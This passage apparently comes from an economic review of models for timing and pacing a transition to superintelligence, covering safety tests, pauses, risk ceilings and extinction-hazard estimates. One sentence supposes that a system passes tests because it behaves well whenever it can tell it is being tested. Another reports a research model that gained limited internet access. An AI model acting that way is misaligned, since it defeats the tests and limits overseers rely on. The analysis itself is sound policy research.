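The company should therefore wait, although building now would be profitable. By waiting, it gives up this year's income, which corresponds to the deaths and postponed benefits in the timing models. If widgets sold for $300 this year and later prices were unchanged, building now would yield $400 and the company shouldn't wait.

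Fisher argues that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is equivalent to Arrow and Fisher's, but this holds only if waiting would be best even without the information. In the factory example, Dixit and Pindyck's measure is $135, the difference between the best plan with the option to wait ($345) and building now ($210). Arrow and Fisher's measure is about $155, the difference between waiting with the information and waiting without it. In the no-preparation test, Dixit and Pindyck's measure is zero and Arrow and Fisher's is 13 years. Anyone who uses an option value from this literature therefore needs to check which measure it is.

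A project's benefits may need to far exceed its cost before it is worth doing now. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, let both the benefits and the cost vary randomly over time. For reasonable inputs, they found it best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost. Their 1982 working paper of the same title shows that a constant chance of the benefits disappearing acts like a higher interest rate, just as the background hazard adds to the discount rate when the aim is to reach a valuable future.

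### Tests that are often wrong

A perfect test of a crossing is unlikely to exist. Bostrom adds weaker tests to his multiphase model, in which safety work speeds up once the system exists and later slows down. The technology's risk is unknown in this model, and is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. He describes these as the risks when the system first exists, but his printed results follow only if they are the risks today, before any safety work done between now and then has lowered them.

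Researchers run a new test each time safety work cuts the risk by another 20 percent, because Bostrom assumes that learning to build good tests is part of learning to make the system safe. With ordinary progress of 10 percent a year, tests come about two, seven and eighteen months after the system arrives, and then roughly every two years for a while. If the risk at the time of the test is r, the system fails with probability r and otherwise passes. Decision-makers then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of each of the seven cases by that case's 1 − r after a pass, or by its r after a fail, and then rescale the results to add up to one.

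Suppose the system already exists. The average risk starts at 50 percent, and safety work has lowered it to 40 percent by the first test. Passing that test lowers the estimate to 24 percent, while failing raises it to 64 percent. After two passes, the estimate is 13 percent, compared with 32 percent without any tests. But a system that began with a 99 percent risk still passes the first test about one time in five, and a few tests cannot reliably distinguish a risk of 10 percent from one of 20 percent.

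The solution is a rule for when test results are good enough to cross. Bostrom finds it by working backward from a distant final date, comparing crossing with waiting at each step. The table shows five of his eight scenarios, using his middle settings for discounting, quality of life and risk aversion. Each pause starts on the day the system exists.

| System arrives | Ordinary yearly fall in risk | Best fixed pause without tests | Average pause with tests | Average risk at crossing, without tests | With tests | Gain in expected utility |
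|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| Now | 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 3.0% |
| In 5 years | 10% | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| In 20 years | 5% | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| In 20 years | 10% | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.1% |

Testing always helps, though it doesn't always make the crossing safer. In four of the eight scenarios, people wait longer on average and cross at a lower risk. In the other four, they cross sooner, at the same or slightly higher risk, because passed tests make them confident enough to stop waiting.

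Individual results vary widely around the averages. In the scenario where the system arrives in five years, the pause with tests depends heavily on how dangerous the technology really is.

| Crossing risk today | Best pause if people know the risk | Average pause if they have to rely on tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 months | 6.6 months |
| 20% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 3.1 years |
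| 80% | 3 years | 4.8 years |
| 95% | 4.5 years | 5.4 years |

If people had no tests and didn't know the risk, they would pause for 1.5 years in every row of the table. With tests, the average pause is shorter than 1.5 years if the risk is 5 or 20 percent and longer if it is 50 percent or more. At every level of risk in the table, the average pause with tests is also longer than the pause would be if people knew the risk, because even a safe system sometimes fails a test, and the next test may be two years away.

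The gains are small partly because Bostrom's tests are rare and crude, as he points out. The model also leaves out that real tests could show researchers what to fix. But it favors testing by treating each result as independent, which makes a dangerous system unlikely to pass several tests in a row. If a system passes because the tests all miss the same flaw, or because it behaves well whenever it can tell that it is being tested, a fifth pass adds little evidence to the first. Tests also don't help if the decision-makers would go ahead regardless of the results. Bostrom calls their willingness to act on the results crucial, and the perfect test above was worth less than the year it took when people had no good response to a bad result.

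### Learning by waiting or learning by use

Bostrom's tests take place before anyone makes the transition, but people discover the harms of many technologies by using them. In their reply to Freeman, Fisher and Hanemann distinguished independent learning, which provides information about development without any development, from dependent learning, which requires some development. Biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without clearing the land, but an oil company may have to drill a well off the California coast to find out whether there is any oil. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more often the relevant case for environmental decisions. They accepted that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, with the amount depending on whether a small project, such as a single well, would provide the information.

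Nearly forty years later, economists writing about AI reached opposite conclusions for the same reason. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Society starts with a probability μ that such a disaster will happen and lowers it with each year that passes without one. If μ starts at 50 percent and a disaster that is coming has a hazard rate of 10 percent a year, ten years without one lower μ to 27 percent and twenty lower it to 12 percent. A year without a disaster lowers μ just as much when nobody is using the technology.

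In a simple version of the model, a sector should adopt the new technology when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are what the sector would produce with the old and new technologies, and g_O and g_N are the rates at which these amounts grow. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, λ is the hazard of a disaster if one is coming, η is the chance that the sector is stuck with the new technology when it strikes, and ρ is the discount rate. The bracket is the loss to a stuck sector, which permanently loses the old output and suffers damage D ≥ 1 for every unit the new technology produces.

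Society learns by waiting, not by adopting, so the best path starts slowly and speeds up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. At least when the possible damage is large, raising the technology's growth rate eventually makes slower adoption optimal. The damage grows along with the technology, and when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little. As g_N approaches ρ, the last term becomes very large and adoption falls to zero. In Bostrom's model, a larger benefit from success makes the best time for the transition slightly earlier, because if the transition fails, people lose only the lives they would otherwise have had, whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's model failure leaves behind a growing harm.

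Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that information arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology, which he calls "lab learning", and compares it with learning by doing. His model has two periods. Full use brings a benefit b in each period and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. If a fraction x of the economy uses a harmful technology in the first period, the chance of discovering the harm by the second period is also x.

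If use is reversible, a planner should adopt the technology everywhere at once as long as

μ < (1 + β)b/(d + βb)

where μ is now the probability that the technology is harmful and β is how much the second period counts compared with the first. With a benefit of 1, damage of 2 and β of 0.9, the limit is 66 percent. If nobody could learn anything, it would be 50 percent. Someone who thinks the technology is probably harmful may therefore still want to try it, because they can stop if they are right.

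If use is irreversible, the best first-period share is often in between:

x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2βμ(d − b))

Both formulas correct algebra slips in the 2024 draft. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 40 percent would adopt everywhere if there were nothing to learn, but adopts in only 78 percent of the economy when use is informative. A planner who puts the chance at 52 percent would not adopt at all if there were nothing to learn, but adopts in 46 percent of the economy to find out whether the technology is harmful. When learning comes from a lab instead, the first planner delays all adoption if the lab has more than a 56 percent chance of detecting a real harm, and the second waits whatever that chance is.

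| How people learn | Reversible use | Irreversible use, optimistic planner | Irreversible use, pessimistic planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster adoption | Slower | Faster, unless very pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Slower | No change |

Gans considers harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and study. He argues that labs may miss these harms because the harms depend on how millions of people respond. His argument doesn't apply to a transition that happens all at once and may kill everyone, because if it did, nobody would be left to act on what they had learned.

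### Generations that experiment too little

The people who learn from the use of a risky technology may not be the ones who took the risk. In *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, Pitsuwan (2022) models generations that each live for two periods. The young decide whether to use a technology that benefits only them. If it is dangerous, each use may cause a catastrophe that hurts both young and old. Every use without a catastrophe makes the next generation more confident that the technology is safe. People learn nothing if the technology goes unused, so a society that starts out too worried to try it never will.

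Selfish generations can be too willing to use the technology, because they ignore the harm to the old, or too reluctant, because they ignore the value of what later generations would learn. Suppose each use brings a benefit of 0.1, a dangerous technology causes a catastrophe half the time, and a catastrophe does a harm of 1 to each generation alive. If each period counts for 95 percent as much as the one before, a planner who cares about every generation would try the technology as long as the chance that it is dangerous is below 54 percent. Selfish generations would be too cautious, with a limit between 14 and 38 percent, depending on what they expect the next generation to do. If each period counts only half as much as the one before, the planner's limit drops to 14 percent, and selfish generations take too much risk, with a limit between 16 and 27 percent.

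Concern for the future therefore favors more experiments in Pitsuwan's model, but a longer wait in Binder's. This is partly because the catastrophe in Pitsuwan's main model is temporary, so later generations survive it and know to avoid the technology.

Learning is therefore a reason to delay only if people can get the information without taking the irreversible step. For superintelligence, the answer may differ between building a system and releasing it. Bostrom's tests can't begin until the system exists, which is a reason to build it sooner, but they don't require releasing it. If building it is enough to cause the catastrophe, building it is the irreversible step, and people have to learn what they can from weaker systems.

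## Crossing gradually instead of on one date

People who learn about a dangerous technology from weaker versions of it make the transition in many small steps, so they choose a speed instead of a date. Going faster shortens the time they spend with each dangerous version, but it may also make each step more dangerous.

### Why speed can lower the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe progress as a rise in the level of technology, A, and give each level its own yearly hazard, δ(A). One can add up the total hazard X over time or, equivalently, over levels:

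X = ∫ δ(A(t)) dt = ∫ (δ(A)/v(A)) dA

Here v(A) is the speed of progress at level A, so 1/v(A) is the time spent there. The chance of survival is e^(−X). Suppose ten levels each carry a hazard of 1 percent a year. Spending a year at each level adds 0.10 to X in total, and spending six months at each adds 0.05.

Faster progress can still look dangerous to people living through it. If the next levels of technology are more dangerous than the present one, acceleration raises the yearly hazard sooner. But society also leaves those levels sooner, which is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner speak of an "illusion of risky growth".

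The result holds only if safety measures speed up along with everything else. In one counterexample, the hazard is A/(1 + t)², where the denominator represents safety measures that improve with calendar time. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is finite and humanity may survive forever. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. Safety also improves with calendar time in the running example, where the crossing risk falls by 10 percent every year regardless of what happens to technology in general.

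### The best speed

Speed can also be dangerous in itself. Suppose the yearly hazard from developing new technology is proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed in levels per year. Each level takes 1/v years, so the hazard per level is proportional to v^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the time, so the total risk in reaching a given level stays the same. This happens when each experiment carries the same risk no matter how many others are under way. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk per level, perhaps because the same few specialists must check twice as many experiments at once. If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the risk per level.

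With both kinds of danger, a crossing at constant speed has a total hazard of

a/v + b v^(ζ−1)

where v is the fraction of the crossing completed per year, a is the yearly hazard that continues throughout, and b is the development hazard of a crossing that takes one year. The derivative is zero when

v* = (a/(b(ζ − 1)))^(1/ζ)

This minimum exists only if ζ is above 1. Otherwise the best speed is as fast as possible.

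The table applies the formula to the running example's starting risk. A one-year crossing carries a 50 percent development risk, so b is ln 2, or 0.693. The formula does not use the preparation curve, because going slowly is what makes the crossing safer here.

| ζ | Best length of crossing, a = 0.1% | Risk of catastrophe | Best length, a = 1% | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As short as possible | 50% | As short as possible | 50% |
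| 1.25 | 62 years | 27% | 10 years | 39% |
| 1.5 | 49 years | 14% | 11 years | 27% |
| 2 | 26 years | 5% | 8 years | 15% |
| 3 | 11 years | 2% | 5 years | 7% |

The crossing takes longest at intermediate values of ζ. When ζ is close to 1, slowing down removes too little risk to be worth decades of exposure, and when ζ is 3, a modest slowdown removes nearly all of the risk. Nobody has estimated ζ for AI or any similar technology.

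Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the abstract of their December 2025 revision that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". The formula also gives a positive rate whenever a is positive, but that rate may be very low. For example, if the only continuing danger were natural extinction, at one in 870,000 a year, the best crossing with ζ = 2 would take almost 800 years. If all the danger came from development, the safest choice would be to stop for good, because society would then never run the later experiments.

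2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the revision, treats the argument as a case against pausing, claiming that a pause only lengthens exposure. This confuses a pause with permanent stagnation, since a short pause can remove more danger than it adds.

### Whether richer societies buy enough safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner base their claim that richer people will pay more for safety on a 2024 model. In the model, A is the most that people could consume and x is the share they actually consume, with the rest given up to reduce danger. The hazard is proportional to A^α x^β, with β larger than α. In the main illustration, α is 1 and β is 2, so a society that doubles its potential consumption and spends the whole increase on safety halves its hazard.

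A planner should keep giving up consumption for safety until the last bit given up is worth as much as the reduction in risk it brings. How this balance changes with wealth depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Bostrom applies the same kind of curvature to length of life. When γ is above 1, the value of a future year has an upper limit however rich people become. Consumption then matters less and less compared with staying alive, and the best hazard eventually falls in proportion to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption. With γ at 1.5, a society whose consumption quadruples should halve its hazard. When γ is 1 or below, the hazard doesn't fall fast enough for permanent survival.

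Their simulation starts in 1949. The hazard reaches 0.1 percent a year today, peaks around the middle of this century and then declines, which gives a 65 percent chance of permanent survival from now on. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

With these parameters, the hazard falls in the long run by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. This suggests that growing richer is no substitute for the 10 percent annual reduction that preparation achieves in the running example, at least for a crossing within the next few decades. The 0.4 percent figure isn't a forecast, because the authors chose some of the parameters to make the illustration clear.

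Safety spending can also change the effect of ζ. Once a society is already paying for safety, a brief acceleration in the model lowers risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With the same parameters, the limit is 5, compared with 1 when policy doesn't respond, because one safety measure protects against every experiment under way at the time. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like this, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. They describe this part of the model as far from a thorough study.

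The model also assumes that governments choose the best policy. Its authors cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that real policy falls far short, and they accept that a severe and lasting failure could reverse their conclusion. They add that the paper gives no reason to oppose regulating risky technologies, since growth in the model is beneficial partly because it brings strict regulation sooner.

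According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, an outline of Thorstad's paper, he objected that the model in an earlier version made consumption the source of danger, when technology is the more plausible source of the worst risks. The 2024 version ties the hazard directly to technology, which answers much of this objection.

A commenter on the forum post *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* suggested that if the hazard is low now and the peak ahead is very high, stagnation might be better than climbing toward the peak. Stagnation can't secure permanent survival, because any constant hazard eventually causes a catastrophe, but it can be the better choice over a limited period. A society that stopped at a hazard of 0.01 percent a year would have a 90 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, which is better than its chances if the peak carries a total risk of 50 percent.

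### How long to run a risky technology

In Jones's model of how long to use a risky AI, consumption grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and the yearly extinction hazard is δ. After T years of use, expected welfare is proportional to

e^(−δT) u(c0 e^(gT))

where c0 is consumption today and death has a utility of zero. Another year of use raises consumption by g but carries a probability δ of losing everything. It is worthwhile as long as

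v(c) < g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and not a speed as before. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. v(c) rises as people get richer, and when it reaches g/δ they should switch the AI off.

The table uses growth of 10 percent a year and a hazard of 1 percent, so the limit is 10. The first three results are Jones's. The last column follows from the same utility functions and gives the largest one-off risk worth taking for unlimited consumption.

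| Curvature (γ) | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk | Acceptable risk for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | Anything below 100% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 8% |

With γ at 2, even infinite wealth is worth only a sixth more than life today, so there is little reason to gamble. If the hazard is 2 percent instead of 1, the limit falls to 5, below the current value of life, so the average American should never switch the AI on, whichever row applies.

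Poorer people should accept more risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own annual consumption (v = 2.5 in Jones's units). Even at a hazard of 2 percent a year, this person would want to run the AI for about 5.4 years, at a total risk of 10 percent.

Far higher risks are acceptable in Bostrom's model than in most of these because the gain is a longer life rather than more consumption. Jones likewise finds that if AI also reduces mortality, large risks can become acceptable even when γ is 2 or more, because the gains are "in the same units" as the danger and don't lose value as people get richer.

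Houlden's extension of Jones's model shows a similar effect for population. If the AI also makes the population grow at rate n, and the planner counts additional people equally, the limit becomes g/(δ − n). Population growth of 1 percent a year therefore reduces a 2 percent hazard to an effective 1 percent, and with γ at 2 the planner runs the AI for 4.5 years instead of not at all.

Houlden also lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year without AI. This makes the gamble less attractive, since people can become rich more safely. In the case closest to γ = 1, with a hazard of 1 percent, the best period of use shrinks from 37 years to 15.

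He then considers a six-month pause that lowers the AI's yearly hazard from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Running the AI would bring growth of 30 percent a year. The pause raises welfare only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9 percent. The effects range from a loss of about 0.4 percent of the future's discounted value to a gain of 3.3 percent.

Longer pauses can be better. Suppose that in Jones's simple model, with γ at 2, an initial hazard of 1 percent and a discount rate of 2 percent, each year of pause lowers the AI's hazard by 10 percent, as preparation does in the running example. The best pause is then about 24 years. Afterward the planner uses the AI for the equivalent of 29 years, compared with 4.5 without a pause, but the total extinction risk is halved, to about 2 percent.

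### A ceiling on danger and a deadline for progress

In Gan's model, safety comes from research, which needs computing power that the company could use for something else. At full speed, the company devotes 45 percent of its computing power to customers, 50 percent to making AI more capable and 5 percent to safety. Its total computing power doubles every six months. The 18-month development period starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering.

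At capability F, the monthly hazard is

λ = [a(F) + b(F)v] e^(−S)

where a(F) is the hazard from having such a system, b(F)v is the hazard from advancing at speed v, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Development hazard is proportional to speed, so ζ is 1. Adding ln 2, or 0.693, to S halves both hazards, now and later.

In Gan's model, a month of safety research with the usual 5 percent of computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan calls this rate the fitted productivity and derives it from a judgment by the AI Futures Project that requiring companies to demonstrate safety would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. The model represents that requirement as a 12-month pause. Additional computing power has diminishing returns, so giving safety research all of it, 20 times the usual share, makes knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast.

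The regulator wants to promise a ceiling of 0.0492 on the monthly hazard, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also wants to promise a delay of at most 12 months at every stage, because a rival country would need about a year to catch up.

Keeping both promises requires a minimum research productivity. Without safety knowledge, the final system would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, high enough to cause a catastrophe after about 11 days on average. That is 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, so the research takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 for delay. No plan can keep both promises if research productivity is below 17.2/30, or 57%, of the fitted value.

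The minimum of 0.57 depends on how dangerous the technology is compared with the ceiling. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent instead of 75, with the same ceiling and research productivity scale, the minimum would be about 0.35. Gan's tests lower the ceiling along with the danger, so the minimum stays at 0.57.

### Learning first and then replaying development

This minimum isn't enough by itself, because a company that spends all its computing power on safety never develops anything. In Gan's plan, the company does only safety research for the first 12 months. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the full-speed development path with 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent, and give the other 87.5 percent to safety research. Each stage of development then arrives exactly a year later than it would have at full speed.

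This plan keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any plan does. At the fitted productivity, the plan leaves a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At 0.69 times that productivity, the plan's risk rises to 8 percent, and the risk at full speed would be even higher than 75 percent.

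Customers get no service until month 30, so they lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. They lose only 4.1 percent if the regulator has enough evidence to rule out safety research being less productive than the fitted value. In that case, it is enough for the company to promise to learn for 7.5 months and then give 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. The risk is again 8 percent.

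The ceiling alone guarantees much less safety than these results suggest. A hazard that stayed at 0.0492 a month for all 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The plan is much safer because its hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator who wants to limit the total risk would do better to cap the cumulative hazard.

The plan also depends on early safety research staying useful for later systems. If half of that knowledge is lost as capability rises, the plan needs safety research to be more productive than the fitted value implies. Gan also assumes that companies follow the plan and that someone can measure the hazard.

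### When a later pause is better

Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive once a powerful system exists, which favors pausing late. Gan tests this by inserting a 12-month pause at different points in full-speed development. During the pause, the computing power normally used for capability research goes to safety research instead.

| Safety research at the end, compared with the start | Knowledge that stays useful | Best start of the pause | Risk after a pause at the start | Risk after the best pause |
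|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive | All | Immediately | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | Immediately | 15% | 15% |
| Equally productive | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Rising productivity alone doesn't justify waiting, because knowledge gained early protects more of the development still to come. A later pause is clearly better only if that early knowledge also loses much of its value, and even then the gain is three percentage points.

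The ceiling can change the best time to start a pause. In the last row of the table, which uses a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 meet both requirements. An earlier pause fails because the knowledge gained from it fades too much to protect the final systems, and a later one fails because the hazard exceeds the ceiling before the pause starts. At the original ceiling of 0.0492, no 12-month pause of this kind meets both requirements.

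### The pacing proposals of 2026

Gan applies the model to four options that the AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026. The first is a temporary pause in capability research, with all computing power serving customers. The second sets minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. The third requires companies to do AI research with models that are at least nine months old. The fourth caps the existential risk each company poses, for example at 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

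The table shows how much each rule changes the risk of catastrophe, which is 75 percent at full speed. Gan adjusts the rules so that each uses about a year of delay. The last column covers ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works.

| Rule | If safety research achieves nothing | Across ten sets of assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | 5 points higher | 15 to 71 points lower |
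| Early pause | 5 points lower | 21 to 68 points lower, if the freed computing power goes to safety |
| Older models for research | 17 points higher | From 12 points higher to 36 lower |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Development can't finish | From 24 points higher to 74 lower |

Rules that fix the use of computing power make the dates predictable but leave the risk uncertain, whereas a ceiling does the opposite. The ceiling delays development by 25 months if productivity is half the fitted value, and by 52 months if it is a quarter. Under the project's example of minimum shares, development would also miss Gan's deadline. The example leaves 5 percent for capability research, so development would take about 33 months in Gan's model.

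An early pause helps even when nobody learns anything, because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later moves through the most dangerous stages faster. This assumes that ζ is 1. If faster progress instead makes each advance riskier, the rush after the pause could cancel the benefit. Critics of pauses call this an overhang.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a related argument in September. In Gan's summary, slowing capability gains could allow another year or two for safety research and testing, and current models already make that research much more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, the promises are easier to keep, but Amodei gives no figure for how much hazard the research removes, which Gan's regulator needs to know.

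On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. This would replace one crossing with several smaller ones, each with its own test. The pace would depend on how quickly safeguards improved, so slow safety research would mean long delays, as it does under Gan's ceiling.

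They suggest measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that this misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. His objection also matters for the timing models, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner's A and Gan's F both assume that a single number can represent progress. If companies can build more capable models without the number rising, a limit on the number doesn't limit the danger. It is also hard to choose a speed limit without knowing the danger, and to get competitors to respect it.

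According to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. At the start of Gan's scenario, a pause of that length would lower the risk of catastrophe by only about one percentage point. That figure assumes general safety research at the usual pace. OpenAI was dealing with a specific fault, and a few days spent fixing it could lower the risk much more.

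## Estimating the background hazard and the rate of preparation

The evidence behind the models' inputs is very uneven. Statisticians measure individual death rates directly, but nobody has measured how fast preparation lowers the risk of any technological transition. For the other inputs, researchers rely on fossils, forecasting tournaments and educated guesses.

### Individual death rates

For individual death rates, the only real doubt is which single number should represent them.

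Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years is closer to 43 before rounding, and even that is probably low. It is based on life expectancy at birth, which is lowered by childhood deaths that a 30-year-old has already survived. A better average wouldn't remove the gap between the 2.5 percent annual rate that fits people's remaining years and the 0.8 percent that fits current deaths. Depending on which rate is used, the best wait in the running example ranges from 9.4 to about 19 years. Using death rates that rise with age gives a wait somewhat above 14 years.

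### Natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years to limit how high the natural extinction hazard could be. If natural causes had a constant probability μ of wiping out humanity each year, the probability of surviving that long would be e^(−200,000μ). The survival probability is about one in a million at a hazard of one in 14,000 a year, so they rule out any higher hazard. It is 10 percent at a hazard of one in 87,000, which they treat as a less certain limit. If the record begins with the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the 10 percent limit falls to one in 870,000.

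These figures are only upper bounds, and a hazard of zero would fit the survival record even better. The longest record, that of our genus, is the least relevant because the genus survived even though most of its species died out. The bound of one in 87,000 is therefore more appropriate for our own species.

One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation, which could bias the result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the hazard were high, most survivors would have developed science unusually early, so they would look back on a short history. In their main model of this effect, the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. It becomes serious only if developing science early was almost impossible.

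The argument covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the limit does not account for how natural threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilization. For example, a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

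The limit does not cover the risk from nuclear weapons. John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his estimate implies an extinction hazard that year of more than four times their most cautious limit.

### Human-made dangers other than AI

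Most estimates of human-made risk are probabilities for a whole century. If the hazard is constant, a probability P over T years corresponds to a yearly hazard of

h = −ln(1 − P)/T

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, which is 0.18 percent a year. But 10 percentage points of that came from AI, which the model already counts as the crossing risk, so h should exclude it. The other risks Ord considered combine to about 8.7 percent a century, or 0.091 percent a year, which is close to Binder's assumption of 0.1 percent. Including AI in h would move the best crossing date for humanity's survival from year 39 to year 32.

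The largest set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions, put it at 1 percent. Hadshar, who analyzed the tournament's AI forecasts, gives medians of 3 percent and 0.38 percent for extinction caused by AI. Taking these out leaves roughly 3.1 and 0.62 percent for extinction from other causes over 78 years. These figures are approximate because the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total.

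| Source of the estimate | Yearly hazard without AI | Best crossing date for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, all other dangers | 0.091% | Year 39 |
| Tournament experts | 0.040% | Year 46 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.008% | Year 62 |
| Ord, only dangers that build up steadily | 0.003% | Year 70 |
| Natural causes, lowest ceiling | 0.0001% | Year 102 |

The fourth row follows *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese 2022), which sorts Ord's estimates into state risks and step risks. The state risks are nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural disasters, and together they add up to only about 0.003 percent a year. Nearly all the rest comes from engineered pandemics and technologies that don't exist yet, which McAleese treats as separate step risks.

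Much of the estimated danger is not attributed to any specific cause, which makes that part of the estimates hard to test. Unforeseen and miscellaneous human-made risks make up more than half of Ord's total once AI is removed. The superforecasters' medians for nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.09 percent by 2100, so most of their 0.62 percent is unexplained.

People may also struggle to express such small probabilities precisely. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that when members of the public answered in odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An institute staff member replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it would probably be smaller among tournament participants.

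Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but neither group changed the other's views much. The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk unusually seriously. But the superforecasters' record of accuracy comes mostly from questions about the next year or two.

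Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, shows how the disagreement can affect a decision. He converts the tournament's forecasts about engineered pandemics into yearly extinction hazards for a period when small groups can design deadly viruses. The superforecasters' answers imply a hazard of one in 625,000 a year, and the experts' answers one in 4,375. He then asks whether pausing science for a year, to delay the start of that period, would be worth the lost income and health. In the more realistic version of the model, a pause is justified only if the long-run future is worth at least about 19,000 years of the world's present welfare using the superforecasters' figure, or 95 years using the experts'.

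The best crossing date varies less than the hazard estimates do. If engineered pandemics were the only background danger, this 140-fold disagreement would move the best date in the running example from year 52 to year 99.

Even good forecasts leave two problems. Some of the danger from AI belongs in h, because people could use existing systems to design weapons while everyone waits for superintelligence, but the forecasts don't separate this from the danger of the crossing. The forecasters were also predicting the world they expected, not one that deliberately postpones superintelligence for decades. If a successful crossing would have reduced the other risks later this century, their estimates of those risks are too low for a world that waits.

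### How dangerous a crossing would be today

The model needs the probability of catastrophe if the crossing happened now. Most surveys ask about something else.

| Source and date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century | 10% |
| McAleese, August 2022 | Existential catastrophe if superintelligence were created today | 50% |
| Tournament, October 2022 | AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
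| Follow-up survey after the tournament | Extinction by 2100, assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070 | Experts 6%, superforecasters 1% |
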